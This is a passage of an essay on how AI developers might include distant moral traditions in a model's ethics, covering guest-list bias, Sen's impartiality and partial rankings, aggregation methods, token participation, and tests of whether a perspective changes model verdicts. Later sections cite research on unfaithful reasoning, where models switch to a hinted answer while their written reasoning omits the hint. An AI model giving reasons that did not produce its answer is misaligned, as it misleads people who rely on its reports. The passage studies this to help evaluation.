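A developer with a skewed starting point will also have skewed ideas about who is wise, reasonable or worth consulting, so it may pick outsiders who already agree with it. If it asks somebody else to choose, the same problem returns, because it has to choose that person.

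Some accounts of Anthropic's meetings fit this worry. Kadous was surprised to find that the company and the faith traditions "were already aligned". The investor Jenna Nicholas, in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026), recalls mostly what the Bahá'í, Confucian, Christian and Sikh traditions had in common, such as the conviction that people are made for community. But these are weak signs, since the guests may have agreed because the shared view was correct. The criticism from Kadous also suggests that the company did not invite only admirers. Kadous received meals, parking and a few small gifts but no fee, so the company did not buy that agreement. However, unpaid meetings in San Francisco favour people who can spare the time.

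The regress is less hopeless than it looks if the developer keeps passing the choice on to others. Suppose it could consult 100 people, of whom 40 put a daughter's career first and 60 put her father first. The developer also puts the career first, and is three times as likely to invite a person who agrees with it as one who doesn't. On average, 67% of the people it invites will then put the career first, compared with 40% of the original 100.

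If those guests then name the next guests, each with the same threefold preference for people who agree with them, the share who put careers first falls to 51%, then to 43% and 39% in the next two rounds, and eventually settles near 35%. The final group still isn't a perfect sample, but its bias no longer depends on what the developer thought. Sociologists use a related method, called respondent-driven sampling, to reach people who aren't on any list.

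This works slowly if people strongly prefer their own side. With a twentyfold preference, the first group would be 93% in favour of careers, and the fourth would still be 76% in favour. The chain also misses anyone no guest knows. Anthropic took one such step when it asked for names and reached Green through a friend of a friend, but one step leaves most of the first chooser's leaning in place.

A developer could also draw guests by lottery from a stated population, or let its critics choose some of them. It would still choose the population or the critics, but it would not select those guests by how congenial they seem. Publishing the list of groups would also help, because outsiders could then say who was missing. Anthropic could do this without revealing unpublished research.

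### Who speaks for a tradition?

Even with a perfect list of traditions, someone must still choose which of their members to hear. Sen took up this problem in his 1997 essay "Human Rights and Asian Values". Several Asian governments had argued that Asian cultures value order and discipline more than liberty, and that human rights were therefore a Western imposition. Sen replied that about 60% of humanity lives in Asia and that no set of values both unites so many people and separates them from everyone else. He also observed that the people who described Asian values as authoritarian were mostly those in power or their spokesmen.

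Much of the essay shows disagreement within the traditions that these governments invoked. Confucius, asked how to serve a prince, advised telling him the truth even if it offended him. In the third century BCE the Indian emperor Ashoka had inscriptions carved that urged tolerance of other sects. Sen also discusses Kautilya, an Indian writer on statecraft who valued liberty far less, and does not claim that Asia was always liberal. Both authoritarian governments and reformers who favor tolerance can therefore find precedents in these traditions.

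Sen retells a story that is relevant to Maria's friend. A governor boasted to Confucius of a man so upright that he had denounced his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answered that among his people, upright fathers and sons cover up for each other. Sen uses the story to show that loyalty to the family and obedience to the state can conflict severely, although official accounts of Asian values praised them together. A developer that asked a government office for the Confucian view of family duty might never hear about this conflict.

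Small meetings make it easy to treat one guest's view as the tradition's. AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*, Cootsona's account of the March meeting, mentions advice from an earlier discussion about users in despair. A Catholic had suggested reminding these users that they are children of God, and a Buddhist had suggested reminding them that the problem is attachment and that they have no soul. Another Buddhist might accept the doctrine but still think this a poor thing to tell someone in despair.

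Sen's remedy is to listen to dissenters in each society as well as to its officials and religious leaders. For the friend's question, that means hearing from a scholar who defends the duty to care for parents at home, and also from a daughter in Guangzhou who was taught that duty but kept her job. But including dissenters also makes it easier for a biased developer to pick people who agree with it. A developer that puts autonomy first could invite the most individualist reformer from each of 15 traditions and hear the same opinion from all of them. It can guard against this by asking each guest who in their tradition would argue best against them, and inviting that person too.

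## What should happen when the added perspectives conflict?

A developer who consults people from distant traditions, and then those people's best critics, will get conflicting advice and cannot defer to both sides. Open impartiality requires the developer to examine each view, not to accept it.

### Examining a distant view

Suppose a visitor tells Maria's friend that a daughter who leaves her father to live alone disgraces her family, and that her brothers are allowed to bring her home by force. This view is cruel, and the fact that it comes from far away is no reason to accept it.

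She can start with the facts the visitor's argument relies on. He may believe that families fall apart when daughters leave. If he is wrong, as the Athenians were about infanticide, that part of his argument fails.

Then she can ask what other reasons he has. He might say that a father loses his neighbours' respect if his daughter disobeys him. That harms the father, but the visitor also has to explain why the harm justifies using force against the daughter. Many cruel views can be rejected at this point without a foreign standard, because they ignore the interests of a member of the group, which even closed impartiality forbids.

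She can also ask how the distant view holds up when outsiders question it, since it may be as parochial as her own. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen supposes that lynching appeared perfectly just to the people who enforced order that way in the American South. A view should be judged by whether the people who hold it can answer objections from those who don't share their customs and from those it harms. Sen connects the objectivity of a judgment with its ability to withstand this kind of public scrutiny. Counting how many societies hold a view is a poor substitute, since a count taken in 1700 would probably have favoured slavery.

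The friend has to examine Maria's advice in the same way, or she is only screening foreigners. To avoid rejecting views merely because they offend her, she can check whether people inside the tradition make the same objection. If daughters in the visitor's town also condemn the use of force, the friend is not simply applying her own city's morality.

A distant judge can also be humane but badly informed. A retired teacher in Guangzhou might advise the friend to have her father live with her, without knowing that the friend works twelve hours a day and that her father would be alone in a city where he knows nobody. Sen accepts that local knowledge matters, though he thinks global knowledge has some value too. The friend can tell the teacher the missing facts and ask again. If the teacher changes her answer, they disagreed only about the circumstances. If she doesn't, they probably disagree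 about what a daughter owes her father, and the friend should hear the teacher's reasons.

A person who appeals to local knowledge should say which fact they mean, so that others can check whether it is true and whether it would change the verdict. Saying only "you don't know how things are here" is not enough, because an Athenian could have said that to any foreigner who objected to infanticide.

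### An invented example with three traditions

Examination will often leave more than one view standing. In this invented example, the friend has three options:

- **A:** her father moves to her city and lives with her.
- **B:** she gives up her job and moves home.
- **C:** she keeps her job and hires a carer, as Maria advised.

The first tradition places the most value on parent and child living together, and prefers that neither give up more than necessary. It ranks the options A, B, C. The second puts a person's work first but also values companionship for old people, so it ranks the options A, C, B. The third holds that a family should care for an old man in the place where his ancestors are buried, and that care by a stranger is the worst outcome. It ranks them B, A, C.

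A developer could take a vote. Two traditions put A first and one puts B first, so A wins.

Sen's method keeps only the rankings that every surviving view supports, which he calls the intersection. All three traditions rank A above C, for different reasons, but they disagree about how to rank A against B and B against C. The result is a partial ranking, which orders some pairs of options and leaves others unordered. Because A ranks above C, this rules out C and therefore Maria's advice, but it leaves the choice between A and B open.

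Suppose the developer adds two more traditions, and both rank the options B, A, C. The vote switches to B, three to two, but the intersection still rules out only C. The table includes two other sets of traditions.

| Traditions consulted | Most first choices | Rankings everyone shares | Options left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | A (2 of 3) | A over C | A, B |
| Those three and two more with B, A, C | B (3 of 5) | A over C | A, B |
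| Only the first two | A (2 of 2) | A over B, A over C | A |
| The original three and one with C, A, B | A (2 of 4) | None | A, B, C |

If a vote settles the conflict, a developer can change the result by adding more perspectives that agree with each other. Adding duplicates doesn't change the intersection, which contains only what every perspective accepts. This is an advantage when there is no clear way to decide whether Confucianism, for example, counts as one tradition or several.

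But the result still depends on which traditions the developer includes. If it leaves out the third tradition, A looks like the unanimous choice. If it adds a single tradition that prefers C to A, the intersection rules out nothing. The intersection in effect gives every surviving view a veto, so adding views can only remove shared rankings. A developer that wants a firm answer therefore has a motive to include few views, and one that wants to keep its usual advice available needs only one view that supports it.

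Sen limits the veto to views that have survived scrutiny. He did not think slave-owners had to give up their preference for slavery before anyone could conclude that abolition was an improvement. He looks for agreement among the conclusions of impartial reasoning, and leaves a disagreement unresolved only as a last resort. His approach therefore depends mostly on the scrutiny. Without it, the intersection would come close to the fragile coexistence that Fraser fears.

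### Averaging

Averaging is similar to voting, and Altman's "weighted average" of humanity's moral view is one version of averaging. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) describes another, in which several language models score the acceptability of conduct in everyday dilemmas and a statistical procedure combines the scores into a consensus. The researchers then adjust the models that differ from the consensus by changing the numbers those models use to represent words for moral theories. They take a large difference as a sign that a model represents some theories inadequately or in a skewed way.

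Assuming that a dissenting model is wrong is reasonable if the models make independent errors about something they could all get right. It is a poor assumption when they share a bias, because the dissenting model may be the only one without it. For example, a panel of Athenians that made this assumption would have corrected the one member who objected to infanticide.

### Weighting by credence

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask what a person should do when she isn't sure which moral theory is right. Most of their proposals start from how confident she is that each theory is true, which they call her credence in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reviews the main ones.

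The simplest approach is for a person to follow the theory she finds most credible and ignore the others. The result depends on how she divides up the theories. If she has 40% credence in Confucian ethics and 30% in each of two rivals, she follows Confucian ethics. If she instead counts Confucian ethics as four schools with 10% each, she follows one of the rivals, though her beliefs haven't changed.

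A more popular proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, and its expected value is the average across theories, weighted by the person's credence in each. Suppose the friend has 40% credence in the first tradition, 40% in the second and 20% in the third. The first two each rate living with her father in the city (A) as 10 units better than moving home (B), and the third rates B as 50 units better than A. The case for A is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 8, and the case for B is 0.2 × 50 = 10. On this proposal she should move home, even though she is 80% confident that A would be better.

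This is sometimes the right way to reason, because a small chance of doing something terrible can outweigh a large chance of a slight improvement. But the result here depends on setting the third tradition's gap at 50 units. If the gap were 30, the case for B would be 6 and A would win. Nobody knows how to measure a duty to the ancestors and the value of a career in the same units. One proposal is to treat the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large for every theory. But the conversion between two theories' units then changes from one choice to the next, which can lead a person to make a series of choices that all her theories rank below another series she could have made.

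Some moral theories rank options without assigning them numbers. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give Kant's ethics as a likely example, since it ranks murder as worse than lying but doesn't measure by how much. For such theories they propose a vote in which each theory's ranking is weighted by the decision-maker's credence in that theory. They favour the Borda rule, under which an option earns points for every option ranked below it.

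Their example is a judge, Julia, who is very confident that a man on trial for murder is innocent. A crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can find him guilty, call a retrial or acquit him.

| Theory | Julia's credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | Guilty, retrial, acquit |
| A form of common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial, acquit, guilty |
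| A theory based on duties | 31% | Acquit, retrial, guilty |

If Julia follows her most credible theory, she convicts a man she believes is innocent. The Borda rule selects the retrial, with 1.34 points against 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction, because every theory ranks it first or second. This seems clearly better than convicting him. Sen's intersection would leave all three options open, because the theories don't all agree on how to rank any two of them. To rule out conviction, Sen would have to show that the argument for it fails under scrutiny.

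The Borda rule's result also depends on which traditions are included. If the friend gives each tradition equal weight, A beats B by 5 points to 3 with the original three, but A and B tie at 7 points each when the two additional traditions are added.

Credence weighting is less exposed to a biased guest list, because credences should follow reasons and not the number of guests. Two guests who repeat an argument she has already heard should leave her credences roughly where they were. But credence weighting is more exposed to the skewed starting point that the guests were supposed to correct. A model whose training left it 80% confident in the second tradition will weight that tradition's verdicts at 80%, and distant views will rarely change its answer unless their stakes are enormous.

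*Accounting for Context* (2026) proposes that an AI system adjust credences to the situation when it combines ethical evaluations, and suggests that an assistant could use an individual's own credences. Using the friend's credences would respect her views, but if she had the same upbringing as Maria, it would also reproduce their shared assumptions. The paper leaves open how to stop low-credence theories from having disproportionate influence.

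### What if the model has to act?

One objection to partial rankings is that they may give no answer when somebody has to decide. In Sen's example, three children each claim the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob has no other toys, and Carla made it. Brown (2010), in *On Amartya Sen and The idea of justice*, takes the lesson to be that there is sometimes more than one right answer. But someone still has to decide who gets the flute, and Sen admits that a partial ranking won't help if the reasons for the three claims remain in conflict. Further details may settle it, for instance if Carla is also the poorest.

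Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, answers the objection by distinguishing two standards for a choice. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. In the friend's case, A and B are both maximal and neither is optimal. Sen thinks a reasonable choice only has to be maximal. Buridan's ass, the donkey in the old story, starved because it couldn't tell which of two haystacks was better, even though choosing either would have been better than starving.

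He also distinguishes tentative incompleteness, which more information or thought could remove, from assertive incompleteness, which remains when reasoning is finished. His example of the assertive kind is a man who can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh, which would kill no one, or the murder of a thousand people elsewhere. Sen thinks this man might reason as far as anyone could and still be unable to rank the two. The distinction doesn't depend on this example, in which many people would say the lives obviously come first. A model should therefore ask questions before declaring a tie. If the choice between A and B depends on whether the father could bear to leave his town, the model should ask the friend what the father wants.

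Partial rankings can still settle a lot. Adam Smith would probably have wanted a larger role for markets after slavery than Mary Wollstonecraft, the early advocate of women's rights, but both could conclude that slavery had to end. Similarly, people who disagree about the best scheme of universal health care can agree that adopting any of several schemes would be more just than leaving many people without cover.

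A reviewer in La Vie des idées asks why Sen expects even a consensus against famine if he doubts that everyone would converge on Rawls's principles. Agreeing on one pair of options logically requires less than agreeing on a complete theory, as the three traditions' shared preference for A over C illustrates. But people may still disagree about any given pair, as they did about slavery for centuries. Sen's reply works for injustices that nobody can defend under scrutiny, but it is unclear how many of those there are.

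A chatbot usually doesn't have to make the final choice. It can tell the friend that all the traditions it considered favor living with her father over hiring a carer, explain why they disagree about moving home, and let her decide. An AI agent that acts without supervision may have to pick A or B itself, and Sen concedes that it can't settle the choice by reasoning alone. If it always picks the option most familiar from its training, its skewed starting point will determine the outcome of every case that reasoning leaves open. The developer could have it ask the person affected, choose whichever option is easier to reverse, or, if neither is possible, choose at random.

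An agent could also go wrong by comparing only two options at a time. Suppose the friend has planned A and asks whether she may switch to B. The traditions don't all rank A above B, so the agent agrees. A month later she asks about replacing B with C. The second tradition prefers C to B, so the agent agrees again. She has now moved from A to C, the one option that every tradition considers worse than A. To prevent this, the agent has to remember the options she passed up earlier.

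### Can anyone compare the traditions?

All these methods assume that people can compare what different traditions recommend, an assumption the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre has questioned. According to *Categories and Commensurability in Confucius and Aristotle* (Sim, 2009), MacIntyre accepts that Confucians and Aristotelians agree on some points about the virtues but considers their traditions incommensurable, because each has its own standards for interpreting and explaining things. When they disagree, neither can refute the other by a standard that both accept.

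MacIntyre argues that someone can understand two conflicting traditions and still have no neutral way to choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* describes his example of "bilinguals", people who grow up in one tradition and later join another. A woman raised in a Confucian family in Guangzhou who has made her life in Amsterdam might fully understand both views of a daughter's duty, including the parts that don't translate, but be able to say only which view seems justified to which community.

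One reply draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that people can identify what someone's belief is about only if they share many other beliefs with that person. David Cooper and Michele Moody-Adams apply this to ethics. On their view, Maria can recognise a stranger's belief as a moral belief about parents only if she already agrees with the stranger about much else, such as what suffering is and why it matters. Moody-Adams concludes that fundamental moral disagreement is impossible.

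This conclusion seems too strong, because people can share a value but give it very different importance. The encyclopedia gives an example from the *Analects*, the collection of sayings associated with Confucius. Confucius's student Cengzi, near death, asks his own students to look at his hands and feet. He has kept his body intact all his life as a duty to the parents who gave it to him, and he can be sure only now that he has succeeded. Maria also believes in gratitude to parents, so she can understand him, but her own view would not lead her to a duty this demanding.

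MacIntyre himself describes how members of one tradition can learn from another. If they keep failing to solve a problem they consider important, and members of a rival tradition can explain why, they may have to admit their own tradition's limits or even adopt the rival one. Suppose some people believe that all duties of care are chosen. They keep finding that their parents feel abandoned when looked after by well-paid carers, and they cannot explain it. The view that the relationship between parent and child itself creates duties might explain it. But this process could take generations, and it works only for problems that members of the first tradition recognise.

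The encyclopedia also describes a middle position, in which the amount of agreement varies by subject. Erin Cline, for example, finds a concern with justice in the *Analects* even though the text has no word equivalent to "justice". This position seems the most plausible, since it lets people look for agreement on a particular question without assuming they will find it.

If MacIntyre is right that people in some disagreements lack shared standards for what counts as a good reason, expected choiceworthiness is the most affected approach, because it needs a common scale. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, Van de Poel rejects it for decisions about imposing risks on other people, both because theories can't be compared on such a scale and because the resulting decisions are hard to justify. Sen considers worries about non-commensurability overblown, because someone who loves bananas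 and hates apples can choose between them without a common unit. But his example doesn't address MacIntyre's concern, which is about shared standards rather than units.

The intersection is less vulnerable because it requires only that each tradition rank the same options, whatever its reasons. But the traditions must agree on what the options are. Hiring a carer may count as looking after a father in one tradition and as paying a stranger to do a daughter's duty in another. A developer should therefore let people from each tradition describe the options, and propose new ones, before anyone ranks them. For example, Maria and her critic argued about whether the friend should move home, but neither suggested that the friend's father might come to live with her.

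## How can token inclusion be told from inclusion that matters?

Token inclusion means naming or quoting a perspective without giving it any chance to affect the conclusion. For example, a developer can invite people from several traditions to describe the options and still ignore everything they say. Readers can rarely detect this from the conclusion alone, because a developer who weighed a Confucian argument and rejected it may reach the same answer as one who never considered it.

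### Arnstein's ladder

City planners faced this problem long before AI developers did. Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranked the ways American officials involved poor residents in federal programmes according to how much power each gave the residents over the result. Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for one of these programmes.

| Level | Rungs, from the bottom up | What happens |
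|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | Officials try to win residents' support or "cure" them |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Residents listen, speak and advise, but officials decide |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Residents negotiate, hold most of the seats or run the programme |

In New Haven, officials wrote a funding proposal and then called a large meeting to consult residents about it. They asked for a show of hands on a health clinic and described this as participation in planning. Elsewhere, surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most had answered without knowing their options, and Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

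Planners in Denver assumed that residents whose local shops overcharged them needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Although the residents changed the plan, Arnstein discusses the case under consultation, one of the token rungs on her ladder of participation.

The Denver case suggests that the ladder fits only one of Sen's two grounds for including people. It measures how much power they have, which matters when they have a claim to take part because the decision affects them, but when they are included because they may know something, what matters is whether their reasons can change the decision. A nurse abroad, for example, doesn't need a vote on whether Maria's friend moves home. But power also guarantees people a hearing, since residents without it depend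 on officials being willing to listen.

### Participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, brought this criticism to AI. They warned of "participation-washing", in which involvement that exploits people or changes nothing is presented as participation. They distinguished three forms. In participation as work, people produce and label the data that models learn from, often without consent or pay. Participation as consultation consists of short projects such as workshops. Participation as justice requires long partnerships that benefit both sides, which they doubted a company could manage. Consultation can become a performance. For example, a city may require a workshop before it grants a permit, and the experts may hold one but ignore what people tell them.

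Later writers have disputed where participation begins. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), people participate only if they know they are participating. On that view, someone whose old forum post ended up in a training set supplied text without participating. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) compares Sloane and colleagues' three forms of participation with Arnstein's ladder. *The urban right to AI* (2026) puts user surveys and one-off consultations on the ladder's token rungs unless they give people an enforceable right to influence the outcome.

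By that standard, both Anthropic's meetings and OpenAI's survey were token. This seems too harsh if the purpose is to learn something, because OpenAI changed some of its rules in response to the answers.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 AI projects with a documented way for outsiders to influence decisions. Participants most often helped to define the problem, evaluate the system or oversee it, and less often took part in developing or training the model. Mushkani searched mainly English and German sources, so the catalogue may miss projects elsewhere. But if the pattern holds, outsiders seldom have a say when a model acquires its starting point.

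### Four signs in an answer

A reader can look for several signs of token inclusion in a model's answer to Maria's friend.

The answer may name the view without using it. It might begin "Drawing on Confucian, African and Western thought" and then tell her to keep her job for reasons that would be the same without that phrase. The small model did something similar when it selected ten moral grounds but used only two.

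The answer may reduce the view to a slogan, such as "Confucianism teaches respect for parents". Maria already believes in respecting parents, so the slogan can't conflict with the advice. It leaves out the claim that could, which is that a daughter owes her father care whether or not she agreed to give it. A quick check is whether anyone involved would disagree with the view as stated.

A distant perspective may come after the decision, as it did in New Haven. If a model gives its verdict first and then surveys four traditions, it probably didn't use them to reach that verdict. Even when the survey comes first, the model may not have used it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes research in which models kept writing out their reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

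Finally, the answer may judge the view by standards that the view had no chance to influence. On Arnstein's placation rung, residents can advise as much as they like, but officials decide whether the advice is legitimate or feasible. A model might similarly reject the Confucian argument because moving home would not serve the friend's own goals, even though the argument was that her goals are not the only thing that counts. This sign is the hardest to apply, because every reasoner has to judge by some standard. It applies when the standard was not open to revision, as when a developer writes the scoring guide for good answers before anyone from the tradition sees it and will not change it afterwards.

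### Running the model with and without the perspective

A model can avoid the more obvious signs of token inclusion by writing a longer and more respectful answer, so a developer also needs to test whether the perspective affects what the model concludes. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a similar check for public projects, a ledger that links each contribution to the change it led to and to a test anyone can run before and after the change. Mushkani looked for such links in the documents of four urban AI projects and found partial records in three and none in the fourth.

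For a distant moral perspective, the test could go as follows.

1. Put each dilemma to the model several times and take its most common verdict as the reference. Run it once more and count how often the verdict differs.
2. Add an irrelevant text as long as the argument to be tested, and count again.
3. Add only the name of the tradition, with enough irrelevant text to reach the same length.
4. Add the full argument, with the tradition's name and then without it.
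5. Repeat every condition with the answer options in the opposite order, and with the added text after the dilemma instead of before it.
6. Ask people from the tradition whether the argument states their view correctly, and whether the model's answers restate it correctly.

The plain reruns are necessary because a model can give different verdicts on the same dilemma. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from Reddit. GPT-4.1's verdicts varied across three runs on 3.9% of the dilemmas, and DeepSeek V3's on 13.4%. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather in the story, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is between those two rates.

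Other changes had much larger effects. Retelling the conflict from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%, and moving the same instructions elsewhere in the prompt changed 22.5%. A developer who adds an argument should therefore leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Newer models may be steadier. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios, though ten pairs is a small sample.

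The irrelevant text controls for what Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) call a placebo effect in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*. They added cultural and non-cultural cues to prompts for four models. Three of the models changed their answers significantly in response to both kinds, even on questions that had nothing to do with culture.

Suppose a developer runs the test on a set of dilemmas and gets these invented results.

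| What the developer adds | Verdicts that change | Difference from irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a plain rerun) | 6% | |
| Irrelevant text | 9% | |
| The tradition's name alone | 9% | 0 points |
| The full argument | 17% | 8 points |

The name adds nothing, and the argument adds 8 points. If the developer had compared these figures with plain reruns, the name would have seemed to add 3 points and the argument 11.

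The number of dilemmas also affects how precisely we can estimate the argument's effect. If the developer used 1,000 and we treat the runs as independent samples, the 95% range for the effect is about 5 to 11 points. With only 100, it would be about −1 to 17 points, so the argument might have had no effect.

The developer should also check which way the verdicts moved. Among 1,000 dilemmas, the irrelevant text changed 90 verdicts, perhaps 45 toward the argument's conclusion and 45 away from it. If the argument changed 125 verdicts toward its conclusion and 45 away, all 80 additional changes were toward that conclusion. If it changed 85 each way, it made the verdicts less stable without shifting them toward its conclusion overall.

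Some verdicts change easily because the model was undecided to begin with. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates these from verdicts that were firm until the context changed, and finds that some decisive models still often reverse their verdicts when a story becomes more emotional. A developer can make the same distinction by running each dilemma 20 times per condition. A move from 19 answers out of 20 for keeping the job to 6 is much better evidence that the inclusion matters than a move from 11 to 9.

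### What a name can do

The name added nothing in the invented example, but real labels can have large effects. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements and varied the stated author of each one. All four agreed less when the stated author was "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics.

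In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The label had led the model to judge the statement by what such a person ought to think. A model that reads "a Confucian argument" might likewise respond to what it expects Confucians to argue, so the test includes the argument without its name. If the argument adds 8 points with the name and 12 without it, the label is making the model discount the argument.

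Testing one label also gives only weak evidence about how a model treats a whole tradition. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that models' responses differed more when researchers changed the type of cue for one group than when they changed the group and kept the type of cue. A developer should therefore try several cues, such as "Confucian", "from Guangzhou" and a Chinese surname, before concluding that naming a tradition has no effect.

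### Can the model's stated reasons settle the matter?

The reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer, so reading it is an easier but unreliable way to check whether the perspective played a part. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure in which researchers add a misleading hint to a question and the model switches to the hinted answer, while its written reasoning barely changes and never mentions the hint. The paper sets three conditions for faithful reasoning: it determines the answer, it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and the model uses it.

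A model can fail these conditions in opposite ways. The added Confucian text might cause it to tell the friend to move home, but the model might give only her father's loneliness as the reason, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the text had no influence. Or the model might discuss filial duty for three paragraphs without the discussion affecting its answer.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. These findings are less reassuring for moral questions than for hard mathematics, because a model can usually produce a moral verdict without reasoning its way there. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier evidence that faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning, so faithful reasoning on logic puzzles may not carry over to moral questions.

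In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had other models classify the moral reasons in more than 600 answers from 13 models. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. In most models, the stated reasons broadly matched the choices. A few models, including Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for what the researchers considered lower-stage choices.

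The second finding is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at any stage can choose either option. The scale also ranks abstract principles above social expectations, so a sincere argument from a daughter's duty might score as less mature than a vague appeal to human dignity. The scale would then be a poor way to detect whether a model has taken a Confucian view seriously.

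Visible second thoughts are not good evidence of scrutiny either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva searched three models' written reasoning for signs that the models had rechecked their conclusions. On dilemmas where the models rechecked under all three prompt formats, verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% on dilemmas with no rechecking. Hard cases probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement, so this doesn't show that rechecking does harm. But a model may write "but wait" several times and still give a verdict that depends on the prompt format.

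A stated reason is more useful once tested. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test in which the developer changes the factor that the model called decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the model's reasoning implies. If the model says the friend should move home because her father is alone all day, the developer can rewrite the story so that his sister lives with him. If the advice stays the same, his being alone was not decisive.

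### Lessons from cross-cultural audits

Cross-cultural audits of models have already run into many of these problems. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. An audit that used only one format could easily report a cultural leaning that would disappear in another.

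This problem affects the with-and-without test less, because the format stays the same in every condition. The result may still hold only for that format, so the developer should repeat the test in others. Khan and colleagues also found that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others. A developer who finds that a Confucian argument affects a model's answers about parents therefore can't assume that one would affect its answers about punishment.

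Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, tested four older models on whom a robot should help first, for example three wheelchair users or one in a burning hotel. They collected 57,600 decisions in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They then checked whether the models' choices put the United States, China, Japan and Mexico in the same order as people's choices had in the Moral Machine experiment, a very large online study of whom self-driving cars should spare. The models scored 0.086, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. People may apply different priorities when nobody's life is at stake, so a perfect match might not have been the right target.

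Telling the models which country the robot was in did not reliably help, and also asking them to reason step by step sometimes made their answers match local preferences less well. Adding contrasting examples of local attitudes to the prompt, such as a tendency to favor the larger group, with exceptions, improved the match most consistently. But these examples described the same preferences that Ng and Kasneci were scoring. The models may have learned about the country from them, or may just have followed a hint about the expected answer.

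A model could also score well by following a fixed rule. Some models almost always chose the same option in English, and this counted as tracking American preferences if they chose it less often in countries where people preferred it less strongly. A developer who saw only the score might think such a model was weighing American views, when it would have given the same answer to almost anyone.

### When an unchanged verdict follows real scrutiny

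A model may consider a perspective properly and still keep its verdict. Sen's listener is free to reject every foreign argument, and in the invented example with ten judgments, Maria gave two added judgments full weight without changing her mind. A test that counts only changed verdicts would classify both cases as token inclusion.

An argument can influence a model without changing its verdict, and a developer can detect this by varying the case. Suppose that, without the Confucian argument, the model advises the friend to move home only if her father needs at least 40 hours of care a week. With the argument, the threshold drops to 25 hours. If he actually needs 10, the model tells her to keep her job either way, but the lower threshold shows that the argument counted. The irrelevant text should leave the threshold near 40.

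If the threshold doesn't move either, the model may have found a fault in the argument, which the developer can repair before running the test again. For example, if the model objects that there is no evidence for the claim that paid carers neglect old people, the developer can add good evidence. If the model replaces each answered objection with a new one and never shifts its threshold, it has probably not considered the perspective seriously.

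### When a changed verdict is mere compliance

A changed verdict may only show that the model follows whatever the latest text suggests. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line in which the narrator said most people thought they had overreacted, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points. They point out that this could be a reasonable response to other people's opinions or a susceptibility to how the story is told, and the verdicts alone don't show which.

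The deliberately bad argument proposed earlier for the friend's question can also help test whether inclusion matters. In the invented results, the good argument changed 17% of verdicts. If a bad argument for the same conclusions changed 16%, only 1 point of the good argument's 8-point effect would depend on its quality. The developer can also add an equally good argument from the same tradition for the opposite conclusion, perhaps written by a dissenter. If the model follows whichever argument it receives, equally far in both directions and regardless of how firm its first verdict was, it is probably complying.

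These checks matter most if a developer treats the result as a target. Mushkani warns that a participation ledger could encourage organisations to fill in the fields without sharing power. Similarly, a developer who rewarded a model for changing more verdicts after hearing a distant perspective would train it to give way to bad arguments as readily as good ones.
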